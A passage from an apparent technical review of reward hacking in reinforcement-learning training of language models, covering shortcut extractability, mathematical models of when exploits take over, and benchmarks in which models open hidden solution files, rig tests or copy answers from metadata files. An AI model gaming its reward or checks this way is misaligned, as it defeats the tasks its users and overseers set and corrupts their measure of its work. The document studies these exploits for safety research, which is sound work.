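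They first trained a small recurrent network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was 1.26 and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples, or 200 sequences, were counterexamples. When the target was that the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was 0.001 and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples were counterexamples. The exact value of this second ratio means little because the probes that had seen little data overfitted, and their mistakes lengthened the target's code to nearly 400 kilobits, about twice what sending the labels without a probe would take.

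Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned four pretrained language models, and a recurrent network with pretrained word vectors, to recognise grammatical sentences. They built 20 pairs of targets and shortcuts. In one, the target was subject-verb agreement and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model was almost perfect. The table gives the rank correlation between this share and the ratio of code lengths. A correlation of −1 would mean that pairs with a higher ratio always required a smaller share of counterexamples.

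| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| Recurrent network with word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, the pretrained models learned it even without counterexamples to favour it over the shortcut. BERT and T5 also learned every target with over 99% accuracy when trained on it alone. Their errors therefore came from the competing shortcut, not from an inability to detect the target.

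The strength of the relationship depends on the outcome measured. In a later summary, Lovering and colleagues report correlations with average test performance, where a positive value supports the hypothesis. The correlation is 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, which reverses the order of those two models. For the recurrent network it is only 0.14.

The results are also more informative about easy shortcuts than about hard targets. For RoBERTa, the shortcut's code length alone predicted the required share of counterexamples about as well as the ratio did (−0.73), while the target's code length alone predicted little (0.14). All 20 pairs used one of three grammatical constructions, so the targets may have varied too little for their difficulty to matter. Lovering and colleagues point out that they had not shown that extractability was the cause. Researchers could test this by training a model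 to make one cue more extractable, then fine-tuning the model on the main task.

The trade-off between complexity and errors that Marty and colleagues describe can explain why less extractable targets need more counterexamples. Let $C$ be the fixed cost of a rule's complexity and $D$ the average cost of its errors on each of $N$ examples. The target has the lower total cost, and therefore wins, once

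$$N > \frac{C_t - C_s}{D_s - D_t}.$$

Suppose the target rule is always right but 500 bits more complex than the shortcut. If the shortcut is wrong on a random 10% of examples, its errors add about 0.47 bits per example, and an ideal learner switches to the target rule after roughly 1,070 examples. If the shortcut is wrong on 1%, the switch takes about 6,200 examples, and if it is never wrong, the learner never switches. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and found that neural networks moved between cues in the same order as the ideal learner.

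Researchers have since applied description length to social biases. *MultiContrievers* (2024), which uses it to study document retrieval, cites a 2022 finding that the extractability of gender in language models predicts their gender bias on two tasks. But the measurement has to come before training on the task, because high extractability afterward is not evidence that a model relies on a cue. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) applies the same measure to models trained to avoid certain biases, and reports that the biases became easier to extract.

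Computing either code length this way requires examples that contain the shortcut without the target. A developer who has such examples already knows about the shortcut and could add the examples to the training data. The ratio is still useful for estimating how many to add.

### A test in reinforcement learning

Lovering and colleagues studied only supervised learning. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the design with the smallest version of GPT-2 and PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm from which GRPO derives. The model continued the start of a film review, which had a short prefix, and a separate classifier scored how positive the text was. The reward favoured positive text if the prompt contained the target cue and negative text otherwise. The training prompts contained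 both the target and shortcut cues or neither, except for a chosen share of counterexamples that contained only the shortcut cue.

Cruz and colleagues measured the code lengths on GPT-2 before reinforcement learning, in six tasks:

| Target cue | Shortcut | MDL(s) | MDL(t) | MDL(s)/MDL(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 171 | 907 | 0.19 |
| High score out of ten | The word "review" after the score | 117 | 207 | 0.57 |
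| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "a" at the start | 113 | 174 | 0.65 |
| Dollar sign, after any hash | Hash sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 |
| Dollar sign, before any hash | Hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 897 | 159 | 5.64 |

The first and last tasks use the same two cues with their roles swapped. Without counterexamples, models trained on tasks with a higher ratio earned more reward on test prompts where the cues disagreed. Counterexamples helped, and models needed more of them when the target was harder to extract. To earn a high reward on prompts with only the shortcut, the model needed no counterexamples for the most extractable targets, but it needed a counterexample share of 0.01 in the film task, 0.05 in the score task and 0.5 in the task with an even number of spaces.

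The figure of 0.5 probably does not mean that the model learned to count spaces. At that share, the target is absent from three quarters of the training prompts, so a model that always writes negative text earns a high reward on most of them, including every counterexample. Cruz and colleagues suggest this may be what happened, because the model's reward fell sharply on prompts that contained both cues. They discarded runs that did badly on prompts with neither cue, but negative text is correct on those prompts, so the filter would not remove such a model.

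The model never saw prompts with only the target during training, and its results on them were mixed. More counterexamples clearly helped in the score task, but in most other tasks they did not reliably teach the model to use the target. A model can therefore stop relying on a shortcut without learning to use the target.

The correlation between extractability and reward also appeared with a larger GPT-2 and in four tasks that rewarded toxic or non-toxic text. Cruz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on strings of digits, using the four targets from the earlier number experiment. The ratio for matching first and last numbers was 0.29 in the transformer and 0.001 in the recurrent network, which had a vocabulary of 50,000 numbers instead of ten. Researchers therefore need to measure the ratio again for each model and dataset.

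No one appears to have directly replicated the result with a larger language model or a newer reinforcement-learning method. It remains an early result from small models, with a single shortcut in each task.

### Availability from the neural tangent kernel

Lim and colleagues estimate availability without training a probe. Their measure uses the *neural tangent kernel*, a table of how strongly training on one example affects a network's output on another. For examples $x$ and $x'$, the entry is

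$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x'),$$

where $\nabla_w f(x)$ lists how the output on $x$ responds to a small change in each weight. If the entry is large and positive, a training step that raises the output on $x'$ also raises it on $x$.

Let $g$ be a list of the labels, $+1$ or $-1$, that a cue would give to each example. The availability of that labelling is

$$A(K,g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\|g\|^2 \, \|K\|_F},$$

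where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. Availability is high when examples with the same label under $g$ reinforce one another during training. Networks learn such labellings faster.

In the two-weight model, where the shortcut has three times the amplitude of the intended cue, $\nabla_w f(x)$ is the pair of inputs. With four examples that cover every combination of the two cues, the shortcut's availability is 0.99 and the intended cue's is 0.11, the same 9-to-1 ratio as their contributions to the output. If the examples included only cases where the cues agree, the two lists of labels would be identical and so would the scores. Like description length, this measure can distinguish the cues only if they disagree in some of the examples.

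Lim and colleagues added a patch to the corner of images of handwritten digits and found that its availability rose as they enlarged it from one pixel to seven by seven. They also trained networks to distinguish dogs from cats in photographs where the animal's colour usually matched the label. In a network without pretraining, the shortcut labelling was more available than the true one, and the network relied on the shortcut. In a network pretrained on ImageNet, a photograph collection that includes dogs and cats, the true labelling was more available, and the network mostly followed it. The measure can therefore detect when pretraining has made the intended cue easier to learn.

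The results for real photographs are weaker evidence that availability can predict shortcuts. Lim and colleagues identified the shortcut labelling from the mistakes of a trained network. On the bird photographs, that labelling separated waterbirds on water from everything else. The shortcut labelling was more available than the true one, but after 1,000 training updates with cross-entropy the average difference was only 0.015 for birds and 0.020 for celebrities. For birds, the reported spread across five runs was 0.045, three times the difference.

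This kind of availability also varies with predictivity. When Lim and colleagues made a shortcut agree with the true label more often, its availability rose. Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, could vary the two independently in their artificial data.

The measure failed when there were several shortcuts. Lim and colleagues shrank the birds by 40% and trained a network without pretraining. The network's test predictions ended up closer to the background than to the type of bird, even though the background had lower availability throughout. This happened because there was a second shortcut. About 78% of the training labels were "landbird", so the network first learned to give that answer for every picture. The true labels were closer to this constant answer than the background labels were, which raised the availability of the true labels. The background matched the true label 95% of the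 time and had more influence later in training. A kernel can therefore identify what a network learns first but miss the shortcut it finally uses, which is a serious weakness for tasks with several possible exploits.

### Measures that do not name a cue

Description length and kernel availability both require a list of candidate cues. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a method that needs no such list. It trains a small model for part of one pass through the data, records the loss on each example at a few checkpoints, and sorts the examples into an easy and a difficult group. This takes little compute, but a quick fall in loss shows only that an example contains some easy cue, which could be the intended one or a shortcut.

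*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) shows how such general measures can mislead. OOD, or "out of distribution", refers to test data that differs systematically from the training data. Some researchers explain why one pretraining dataset transfers better than another by estimating how much structure a model can learn from each. Li built two artificial datasets to separate the total amount of structure from the structure that matters for a later task. Each sequence had a long background section and a short ending that could determine the label. Dataset A had a highly regular background but informative endings in only 10% of sequences, while Dataset B had a less regular background and informative endings in 95%.

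Li pretrained a small transformer on each dataset and scored the dataset by how well the model predicted unseen sequences. He then trained a probe to predict the labels and tested it on sequences with altered backgrounds. Dataset A scored better in all three runs, by nearly the same margin each time (1.22 to 1.24). But the probe was more accurate with dataset B in two of the runs, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and about equally accurate with both in the third.

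Two further experiments support Li's explanation. When both datasets had equally informative endings, A kept its advantage in the score but the average difference in accuracy nearly disappeared. When both had the same kind of background, A lost its advantage in the score. Uninformative sequences have random labels, which alone could have favoured B in the main comparison. Li therefore retrained and tested the probes on informative sequences only, and B was ahead in all three runs. This check is imperfect because A's probe then had far fewer training examples.

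Li designed the datasets to produce a reversal, so the experiment shows that one can happen but not how often it does. It also does not refute the ratio $\text{MDL}(s)/\text{MDL}(t)$, which compares two specific cues, and is more relevant to predictions based on overall loss or general capability. A model can predict text from a coding environment very well without the intended solution being any easier for it to learn relative to the exploit.

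### Detecting a cue and discovering an action

All the measures above concern information in the input. In the experiments by Cruz and colleagues, both cues are properties of the prompt, and the model only has to decide whether to write positive or negative text. GPT-2 could already write both, so reinforcement learning had examples of each from the start and only had to link the cue to the behaviour. An agent that picks a software tool because of a superficial cue in the prompt is in a similar position, and description length may help predict its choice.

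Many exploits are sequences of actions that the model must produce before the reward can reinforce them. In the LeetCode environment, a probe might easily detect from the prompt that the loophole exists, but the model may still never try it.

Detecting a loophole can be far easier than finding the exploit. Suppose an exploit requires five choices in a row, each with a probability of one in ten. The whole sequence then appears only once in 100,000 rollouts. A LeetCode run has 400 steps of 256 rollouts, or 102,400 rollouts, so if the probability stayed the same, the exploit would appear about once in the entire run. If it required only three choices, it would appear about once every four steps. The loophole could be equally extractable from the prompt in both cases.

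A developer could measure the description length of an exploit by writing demonstrations of it and training the model to imitate them. Donoway and colleagues designed their measure partly to distinguish fine-tuning that elicits an existing capability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. They note that the two can look the same beforehand, because a model may show no sign of a capability it already has. A short description length would therefore be informative even if the model had never produced the exploit. But it would measure how easily the model learns the exploit from demonstrations, not how soon it would find the exploit by itself. That depends on the model's own samples, which a separate group of forecasting methods uses.

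## How reinforcement learning chooses between solving and exploiting

Once a model has produced an exploit, the reward can make the exploit more common, but the same training also reinforces correct solutions. A simple two-strategy model shows what decides the outcome. It leaves out much of real training, but it separates how often the trained model tries an exploit from how often the exploit works. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues for this kind of approach, in which reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as badly specified rewards.

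### A model with two strategies

Suppose every rollout attempts either the exploit or the intended solution. Let $h$ be the share of rollouts that attempt the exploit. An exploit attempt earns the reward with probability $r_H$, and an honest attempt earns it with probability $r_S$. Before training, nearly all rollouts are honest, so $r_S$ is the starting solve rate. The average reward is

$$\bar r = h\,r_H + (1-h)\,r_S.$$

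Assume that a strategy's share grows in proportion to its current size and to how far its reward exceeds the average. Then

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = k\,h\,(r_H - \bar r) = k\,h(1-h)(r_H - r_S),$$

where $k$ is a constant that sets the speed of training. This is the *replicator equation*, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Growth is slow while the exploit is rare, because training has few exploit attempts to reinforce.

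The equation is easier to solve in terms of the log-odds of exploiting, $\log\frac{h}{1-h}$, which are zero when half of all rollouts attempt the exploit. They grow at a constant rate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{h}{1-h} = k(r_H - r_S).$$

Starting from a share $h_0$, the time until half of all rollouts attempt the exploit is therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{k(r_H - r_S)}\,\log\frac{1-h_0}{h_0}.$$

Suppose the model initially tries the exploit once in 1,000 rollouts and the exploit always works, so $h_0 = 0.001$ and $r_H = 1$. The logarithm is then 6.9. With a solve rate of 20%, as on the standard LeetCode problems, the payoff gap $r_H - r_S$ is 0.8 and $T = 8.6/k$. With a solve rate of 49%, as on the easiest training set, the gap is 0.51 and $T = 13.5/k$. Onset therefore takes about 1.6 times as long on the easier problems. We would need an estimate of $k$ to convert either time into training steps.

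The exploit seems to take over suddenly, even though the log-odds rise steadily. At the 20% solve rate, it makes up less than 10% of rollouts until $5.9/k$, about two thirds of the way to onset, and passes 90% at $11.4/k$.

The table gives the time to one half, in units of $1/k$, for an exploit that always works.

| Initial share of exploit attempts | Solve rate 20% | Solve rate 49% |
|---|---|---|
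| 10% | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| 0.1% | 8.6 | 13.5 |
| One in a million | 17.3 | 27.1 |

Onset depends on both the initial exploit rate and the payoff gap. A model that starts with 1% exploit attempts on the easier problems reaches 50% slightly later than a model that starts with 0.1% on the harder ones. This is one way a higher initial exploit rate can accompany a later onset, as Deng and colleagues observed.

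Onset also depends on how reliably the exploit works. An exploit that works half the time and starts at 0.1% of attempts takes $23/k$ to reach onset when honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, and $691/k$ when they succeed 49% of the time. An exploit that works less often than honest attempts dies out. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) applies a similar distinction to training with a language model as judge. It compares a predictor called exposure with two simpler ones: how often the model produces a type of response and how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

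### How well the growth equation describes gradient training

The replicator equation is exact only for an idealised training method. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects the equation to the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the model's probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that ordinary gradient ascent on a softmax policy, which turns adjustable scores into probabilities, gives a similar but not identical equation.

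The difference is largest for rare behaviour. If a single adjustable number sets the log-odds, ordinary gradient ascent on the average reward gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = k\,[h(1-h)]^2\,(r_H - r_S).$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same squared factor for GRPO with two classes of response. Under the replicator equation, making the exploit ten times rarer adds only a fixed delay of $2.3/k$ divided by the payoff gap. With the squared factor, onset takes almost ten times as long when the exploit starts at 0.01% instead of 0.1%. The ratio between the two solve rates is still 1.6. The model's prediction about solve rates therefore depends less on the training method than its prediction about initial exploit rates does.

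### Exploits too rare to sample

Both equations treat $h$ as a continuous quantity, so even a one-in-a-million exploit starts growing immediately. In real training, the exploit must appear in a rollout before training can reinforce it. If its probability stays at one in a million, a LeetCode run of 102,400 rollouts will contain about 0.1 exploits on average, and roughly nine runs in ten will contain none. The replicator equation nevertheless predicts a takeover at $17.3/k$ when the solve rate is 20%.

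Rad and colleagues point out that this kind of training cannot create a behaviour whose initial probability is zero. With finite sampling, a behaviour with a very small initial probability usually doesn't emerge either. Runs with identical settings can also differ by chance, because an exploit found early has more time to spread. Sampling more rollouts per problem makes early discovery more likely, which is how Deng and colleagues explain why exploitation began earlier with larger groups.

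The one-in-a-million calculation assumes that nothing else in training changes the probability of the exploit before it first appears. But a model that learns to write its own tests for legitimate purposes, for example, might become more likely to replace the official ones.

### Why GRPO reinforces a lone success strongly

GRPO also affects how much a model learns from an exploit once it appears. Researchers call GRPO's signal for each rollout, the reward standardised within its group, the *advantage*. Suppose $m$ of $n$ rollouts on a problem succeed and all successes earn the same reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the standard deviation for rewards of 0 and 1 as

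$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{m(n-m)}}{n},$$

which makes the advantage of each success

$$A = \frac{1 - m/n}{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m}}.$$

LeetCode rewards of 3.5 and 0.5 give the same advantages, because the division cancels the scale. With 16 rollouts, the values are:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
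| 15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

GRPO gives a successful rollout an advantage of about 3.9 when it is the only success in its group, compared with 0.9 when nine rollouts succeed. It therefore reinforces an exploit about 4.4 times as strongly when no other rollout succeeds as when eight others do. As a result, exploits get the strongest reinforcement on problems where legitimate solutions are rare.

Bay and Yearick prove that a problem's total update equals $\sigma$ times the difference between the average direction that favours the successes and the average direction that favours the failures. If this difference is the same size for both groups, a group with one success moves the model about half as far as a group with nine, so having fewer successes does not give the problem as a whole a larger influence on training. But the single success receives all of the positive reinforcement, which nine successes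 would share.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the unequal weighting of problems a "question-level difficulty bias" and attributes it to the division by the standard deviation. Without the division, and with rewards of 0 and 1, a lone success would have an advantage of 0.94 and each of nine successes would have 0.44, so the ratio would fall from 4.4 to 2.1. Removing the division weakens the effect but doesn't eliminate it, because a success still exceeds a low average by more than it exceeds a high one.

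Normalisation also makes the solve rate matter more in the two-strategy model. The expected difference in advantage between an exploit and an honest attempt is $(r_H - r_S)/\sigma$. While exploits are rare, this difference is 2.0 at a solve rate of 20% and 1.0 at 49%, so the log-odds of exploiting initially grow about twice as fast on the harder problems, compared with 1.6 times as fast without normalisation.

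Hard problems also produce many groups with no honest success, and the model learns nothing from these unless an exploit turns up. If the solve rate on a problem is 5%, about 44% of groups of 16 contain no success. At 1%, 85% contain none. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured how often prompts contributed to updates in training with groups of eight. A set of hard prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. When the hard prompts did contribute, their normalisation factor $1/\sigma$ was about 17% larger, a much smaller difference than the one in how often they contributed.

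### Random errors and learnable errors

An exploit succeeds because the verifier, the program that checks answers, accepts a response it should reject. Such false positives are not always dangerous. Rad and colleagues studied a verifier that makes random mistakes. They found that the outcome depends on

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of incorrect responses that it accepts. If $J$ is positive, the share of incorrect responses shrinks towards zero, and the mistakes only slow learning. If $J$ is negative, incorrect responses take over. Training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python with artificial noise in the reward reproduced the boundary at $J = 0$.

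This result offers little protection against an exploit. Suppose that 20% of rollouts are correct, 0.1% are exploits that always pass, and the rest fail. The verifier accepts only about one in 800 incorrect responses, so $J$ is 0.999 and the random-error theory predicts steady improvement. But the accepted errors are all exploits, so the false positive rate rises if the model learns to produce them more often. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates can drift during training. If they drift, $J$ describes only the current direction of training.

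*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy under a fixed training budget or with regularisation. False positives that the model can learn to trigger can make performance stall or collapse, sometimes even when the initial error rate is low. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that, on one fairly simple task, different error patterns caused learning to be delayed, to plateau or to collapse, and that the overall error rate did not predict which. The experimenters specified these patterns by hand, so the results do not show how often each occurs in practice.

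Some systematic errors do not involve a separate strategy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies incomplete unit tests that accept wrong programs resembling honest attempts. In the two-strategy model, accepting these programs raises $r_S$, the payoff of trying to solve the problem, and so narrows the gap between $r_S$ and the payoff of a deliberate exploit.

### The population analysis of verifier errors

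Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a more general account. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and also some incorrect ones, and they divide responses into three groups: correct responses $G$, accepted errors $H$ and rejected responses $N$. Let $p_G$ and $p_H$ be the probabilities of the first two groups, averaged over all prompts. The main variables are

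$$p = p_G + p_H, \qquad q = \frac{p_H}{p}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the verifier accepts a response, which is also the average reward, and $q$ is the *hacked share*, the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. The reward depends only on $p$, so it does not favor correct responses over accepted errors. Moya and colleagues prove that, without further information about correctness, even a complete record of training is not in general enough to determine whether any accepted responses are wrong.

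The probability of a correct response is $p_G = p(1-q)$. Writing a dot for the rate of change,

$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q.$$

Correctness rises because the verifier accepts more responses and falls because more of the accepted responses are wrong. It falls overall when

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p.$$

Exact gradient ascent never lowers the reward, and it raises the reward whenever correctness is changing. So if the inequality holds at any moment, a later policy in the run has a higher reward and lower correctness than an earlier one. The definition by Skalse and colleagues describes this kind of reversal.

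Correctness can improve even as hacks make up a growing share of accepted solutions. Suppose acceptance rises from 40% to 60%, and the hacked share starts at 30%. If the hacked share rises to 40%, correctness improves from 28% to 36%. If it rises to 60%, correctness falls to 24%, even though the reward curve is the same.

Moya and colleagues then ask what makes the hacked share grow. For each group, let $\bar s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in the model's parameters that most quickly makes that group more likely. They show that

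$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\left[(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\|\bar s_H - \bar s_G\|^2\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. For example, a coding update that makes programs more likely to pass might increase the likelihood of rigged tests even more. Leakage can also be negative, meaning that learning to be correct makes the exploit less likely relative to correct responses.

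The second term is *hack bias*. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so this term grows with $q$ and is never negative. It can create a feedback loop in which more exploitation leads to stronger reinforcement of exploitation. But the formula describes only the current step, and the directions $\bar s$ change during training, so growth at one step does not guarantee growth later.

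### Why the two analyses can disagree

The population analysis is consistent with the two-strategy model, but they compare different groups. The population analysis compares correct responses with accepted errors, and both earn the full reward, so there is no reward gap between them. The two-strategy model has a gap because it compares exploit attempts with all honest attempts, including those that fail.

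The two-strategy model is a special case of the population analysis when the exploit always works and training uses ordinary gradient ascent. Its only trainable parameter sets how often each strategy is chosen. Correct and failed honest attempts therefore become more or less likely together, so $\bar s_G = \bar s_N$. Leakage is zero and hack bias equals $q$, so the hacked share grows from any positive starting value.

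Moya and colleagues give an example with one prompt, one response of each kind, and a separate adjustable score for each response. Leakage is then $-1$ and hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows only if accepted errors already outnumber correct responses. With 20% correct responses and 0.1% exploits, $q$ is about 0.005 and the hacked share falls, whereas the two-strategy model predicts that exploits take over from the same starting probabilities.

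The predictions differ because, with separate scores, training can suppress failed attempts while making the correct response more likely. In the two-strategy model, training can reduce failures only by reducing honest attempts. A low solve rate should therefore be most dangerous when the model being trained cannot easily learn what distinguishes its successes from its failures.

Real training lies somewhere between these cases. In the LeetCode runs without countermeasures, the exploit took over, which is closer to the two-strategy prediction. A likely reason is that the same rigged test function works on every problem, so reinforcement of the exploit can accumulate across problems. Learning the algorithm for one problem, by contrast, may help little with the next.

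Moya and colleagues tested their analysis on artificial decision problems and a small language model. In the decision problems, both reward and correctness improved when the hacked share started at 10%. At 30%, correctness improved at first and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

Qwen2-0.5B, a language model, had to replace a sequence of digits by given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

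The demonstrations contained as many correct responses as copied hints, so this result cannot be due to the exploit being much more common in the training data. Reinforcement learning probably favored copying because it is the same simple operation on every prompt, while a correct answer requires the model to apply every rule without a mistake. The experiment did not test this explanation separately. Copying was also already common when the experiment began, so the result is weak evidence about exploits that a model has to discover.

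The analysis also assumes that the verifier and the mixture of prompts are fixed, so it doesn't cover coding environments where the tests or the order of problems change. It classifies responses by whether they are correct, not by what the model attempted. A correct program with a rigged test function therefore belongs to group $G$, even though rewarding it also reinforces rigging tests. As a result, the hacked share can be well below the share of responses that attempt the exploit, as in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. The two-strategy model can count all of these attempts in $h$, but this breaks its assumption that no response both solves the problem and uses the exploit.

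### Improvement, spread and regularisation

The two-strategy model also holds the solve rate constant, while real models get better at solving problems during training. Wong and colleagues report that the average solve rate rose from 20% at the start of training to about 35% by the onset of exploitation. If that rise is steady, the average payoff gap is 0.725 instead of 0.8, and onset moves from $8.6/k$ to $9.5/k$.

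Faster improvement in solving the problems can prevent the exploit from taking over. Suppose the failure rate of honest attempts decays exponentially and falls to 37% of its starting value after a time $\tau$. The payoff gap shrinks with it, so the log-odds of exploiting increase by at most $k(1-r_S)\tau$ in total, where $r_S$ is the starting solve rate. An exploit that starts at 0.1% never reaches 50% if $\tau$ is shorter than $8.6/k$ at a starting solve rate of 20%, or $13.5/k$ at 49%. Learning can thus be slower on the easier set and still prevent a takeover. If the solve rate stayed constant below 100%, an exploit that always works would eventually take over on either set.

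An average solve rate can also hide large differences between problems. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 40% of the time and never solves the rest, for an average of 20%. If it learns about each problem separately, an exploit that starts at 0.1% reaches one half at $6.9/k$ on the unsolved problems and $11.5/k$ on the others. If learning carries over between problems, the exploit could spread from the unsolved problems to ones the model would otherwise have learned to solve. Deng and colleagues include such effects in their simulator.

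Many training runs, including those of Wong and colleagues, also penalise the model for moving away from its initial policy. The usual penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the two-strategy model with rewards of 0 and 1, the penalty stops the growth of the exploit when

$$\log\frac{h}{1-h} = \log\frac{h_0}{1-h_0} + \frac{r_H - r_S}{\beta}.$$

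With $\beta = 0.1$, an exploit that always works and starts in 0.1% of rollouts ends up in 75% of them when the solve rate is 20%, but in 14% when the solve rate is 49%. The solve rate now affects how common the exploit becomes as well as how quickly it spreads. With $\beta = 0.01$, the exploit ends up in nearly 100% of rollouts at both solve rates.

Moya and colleagues note that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not the direction, so it can hold back improvement in solving as well as exploiting. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the best policy under this penalty when training can adjust the probability of each response separately. Under that policy, responses with the same reward keep their initial proportions relative to each other. If a model initially solves a problem in 20% of rollouts and exploits it in 0.1%, exploits remain about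 0.5% of its rewarded responses. If it never solves the problem, all of its rewarded responses are exploits.

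## Tests of trained models with harder tasks or harder exploits

Researchers can also test for an effect of difficulty without training a model. They give a trained model easier and harder versions of a task, or make the exploit easier or harder to find, and count how often the model uses the exploit. These tests can include large commercial models that outsiders cannot train. The tests measure whether a model's current behaviour depends on difficulty, but they are weaker evidence about how the model came to use exploits, because no reward changes the model during the test.

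### Harder tasks with the same exploits

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted loopholes in a collection of text games to create Hack-Verifiable TextArena. The model plays by calling tools and can browse a simulated file system. One file contains the solution, and another contains the game's source code, with a bug that permits illegal moves. The software records every time the model opens the solution file or uses the bug, so nobody has to judge the transcripts.

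They varied the difficulty of three games and left both exploits available throughout. In Wordle, where the player must find a secret five-letter word, they reduced the number of guesses allowed from six to two. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, they increased the number of disks from three to seven, which raises the minimum number of moves from 7 to 127. In the 15-puzzle, a grid of sliding tiles, they scrambled the board with 5 to 50 random moves. Five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5-Codex) each played every game ten times at each of five difficulty levels, for 750 plays in all.

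The exploit rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. Ten games are too few to show much about any single combination, since an exploit rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the evidence comes from how many combinations showed the same trend. The measure is also broad, because it counts opening the solution file as an exploit whatever the model does next. The prompt mentioned the file system without saying whether the model could read other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open files out of curiosity.

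*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that are more like real work: cleaning data and training a model on it, searching server logs, speeding up programs, and rebuilding damaged datasets. In one task, the model must extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 used two tool calls to list the task's folders, find a metadata file that contained the answers, and copy them.

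Each task has a standard and a hard version. The hard versions have two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. The median number of tool calls in successful honest runs rises from 12 on the standard versions to 23 on the hard ones. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the hard versions, and the average rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0.0% to 1.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.6% to 3.4%.

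Those last two differences amount to very few runs. Thaman reports percentages without counts, but the design implies about 275 scored runs per model (40 task instances with six steps each, plus 35 longer chains of steps), which fits the published confidence intervals. If the hard versions had as many runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from no exploits to about five, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about two to about nine. If difficulty had no effect, a gap that large would occur about 6% of the time for each model. Across all 13 models, exploits rose from roughly 160 to roughly 330, which is hard to attribute to chance.

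These counts are estimates, and some published rates do not fit them. For example, DeepSeek-V3 has an exploit rate of 0.4% on the data tasks, but it had fewer than 100 runs there, so even one exploit would have put the rate above 1%.

Thaman's argument relies on the pattern being consistent across models, not on any one model's result. But all 13 models faced the same tasks, so any other difference in the hard versions would also push every model in the same direction. One possible confound is that the hard versions contain more decoy files. Thaman describes the available exploits as unchanged, but the benchmark's file-access policy lists decoys, along with cached answers, as information to keep from the model. If opening a decoy can count as an exploit, the hard versions offer more opportunities for exploits.

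### Harder exploits

Roth and colleagues also kept the task fixed and made the exploit harder. They used Wordle with only the solution file available and hid that file at six levels:

- Level 0: the file is in the model's home folder, and the prompt gives its location.
- Level 1: the file is in the home folder among decoys, and the model has to list the folder to find it.
- Levels 2 and 3: the file is one or two folders further down.
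- Level 4: there are many more folders and decoys.
- Level 5: the file is also encrypted, with the key in a separate folder.

Over 30 trajectories per model at each level, the exploit rates of Claude, GPT-5-Codex and Gemini fell steadily as the level rose. Qwen and Kimi opened the file every time at level 0 and never at any higher level.

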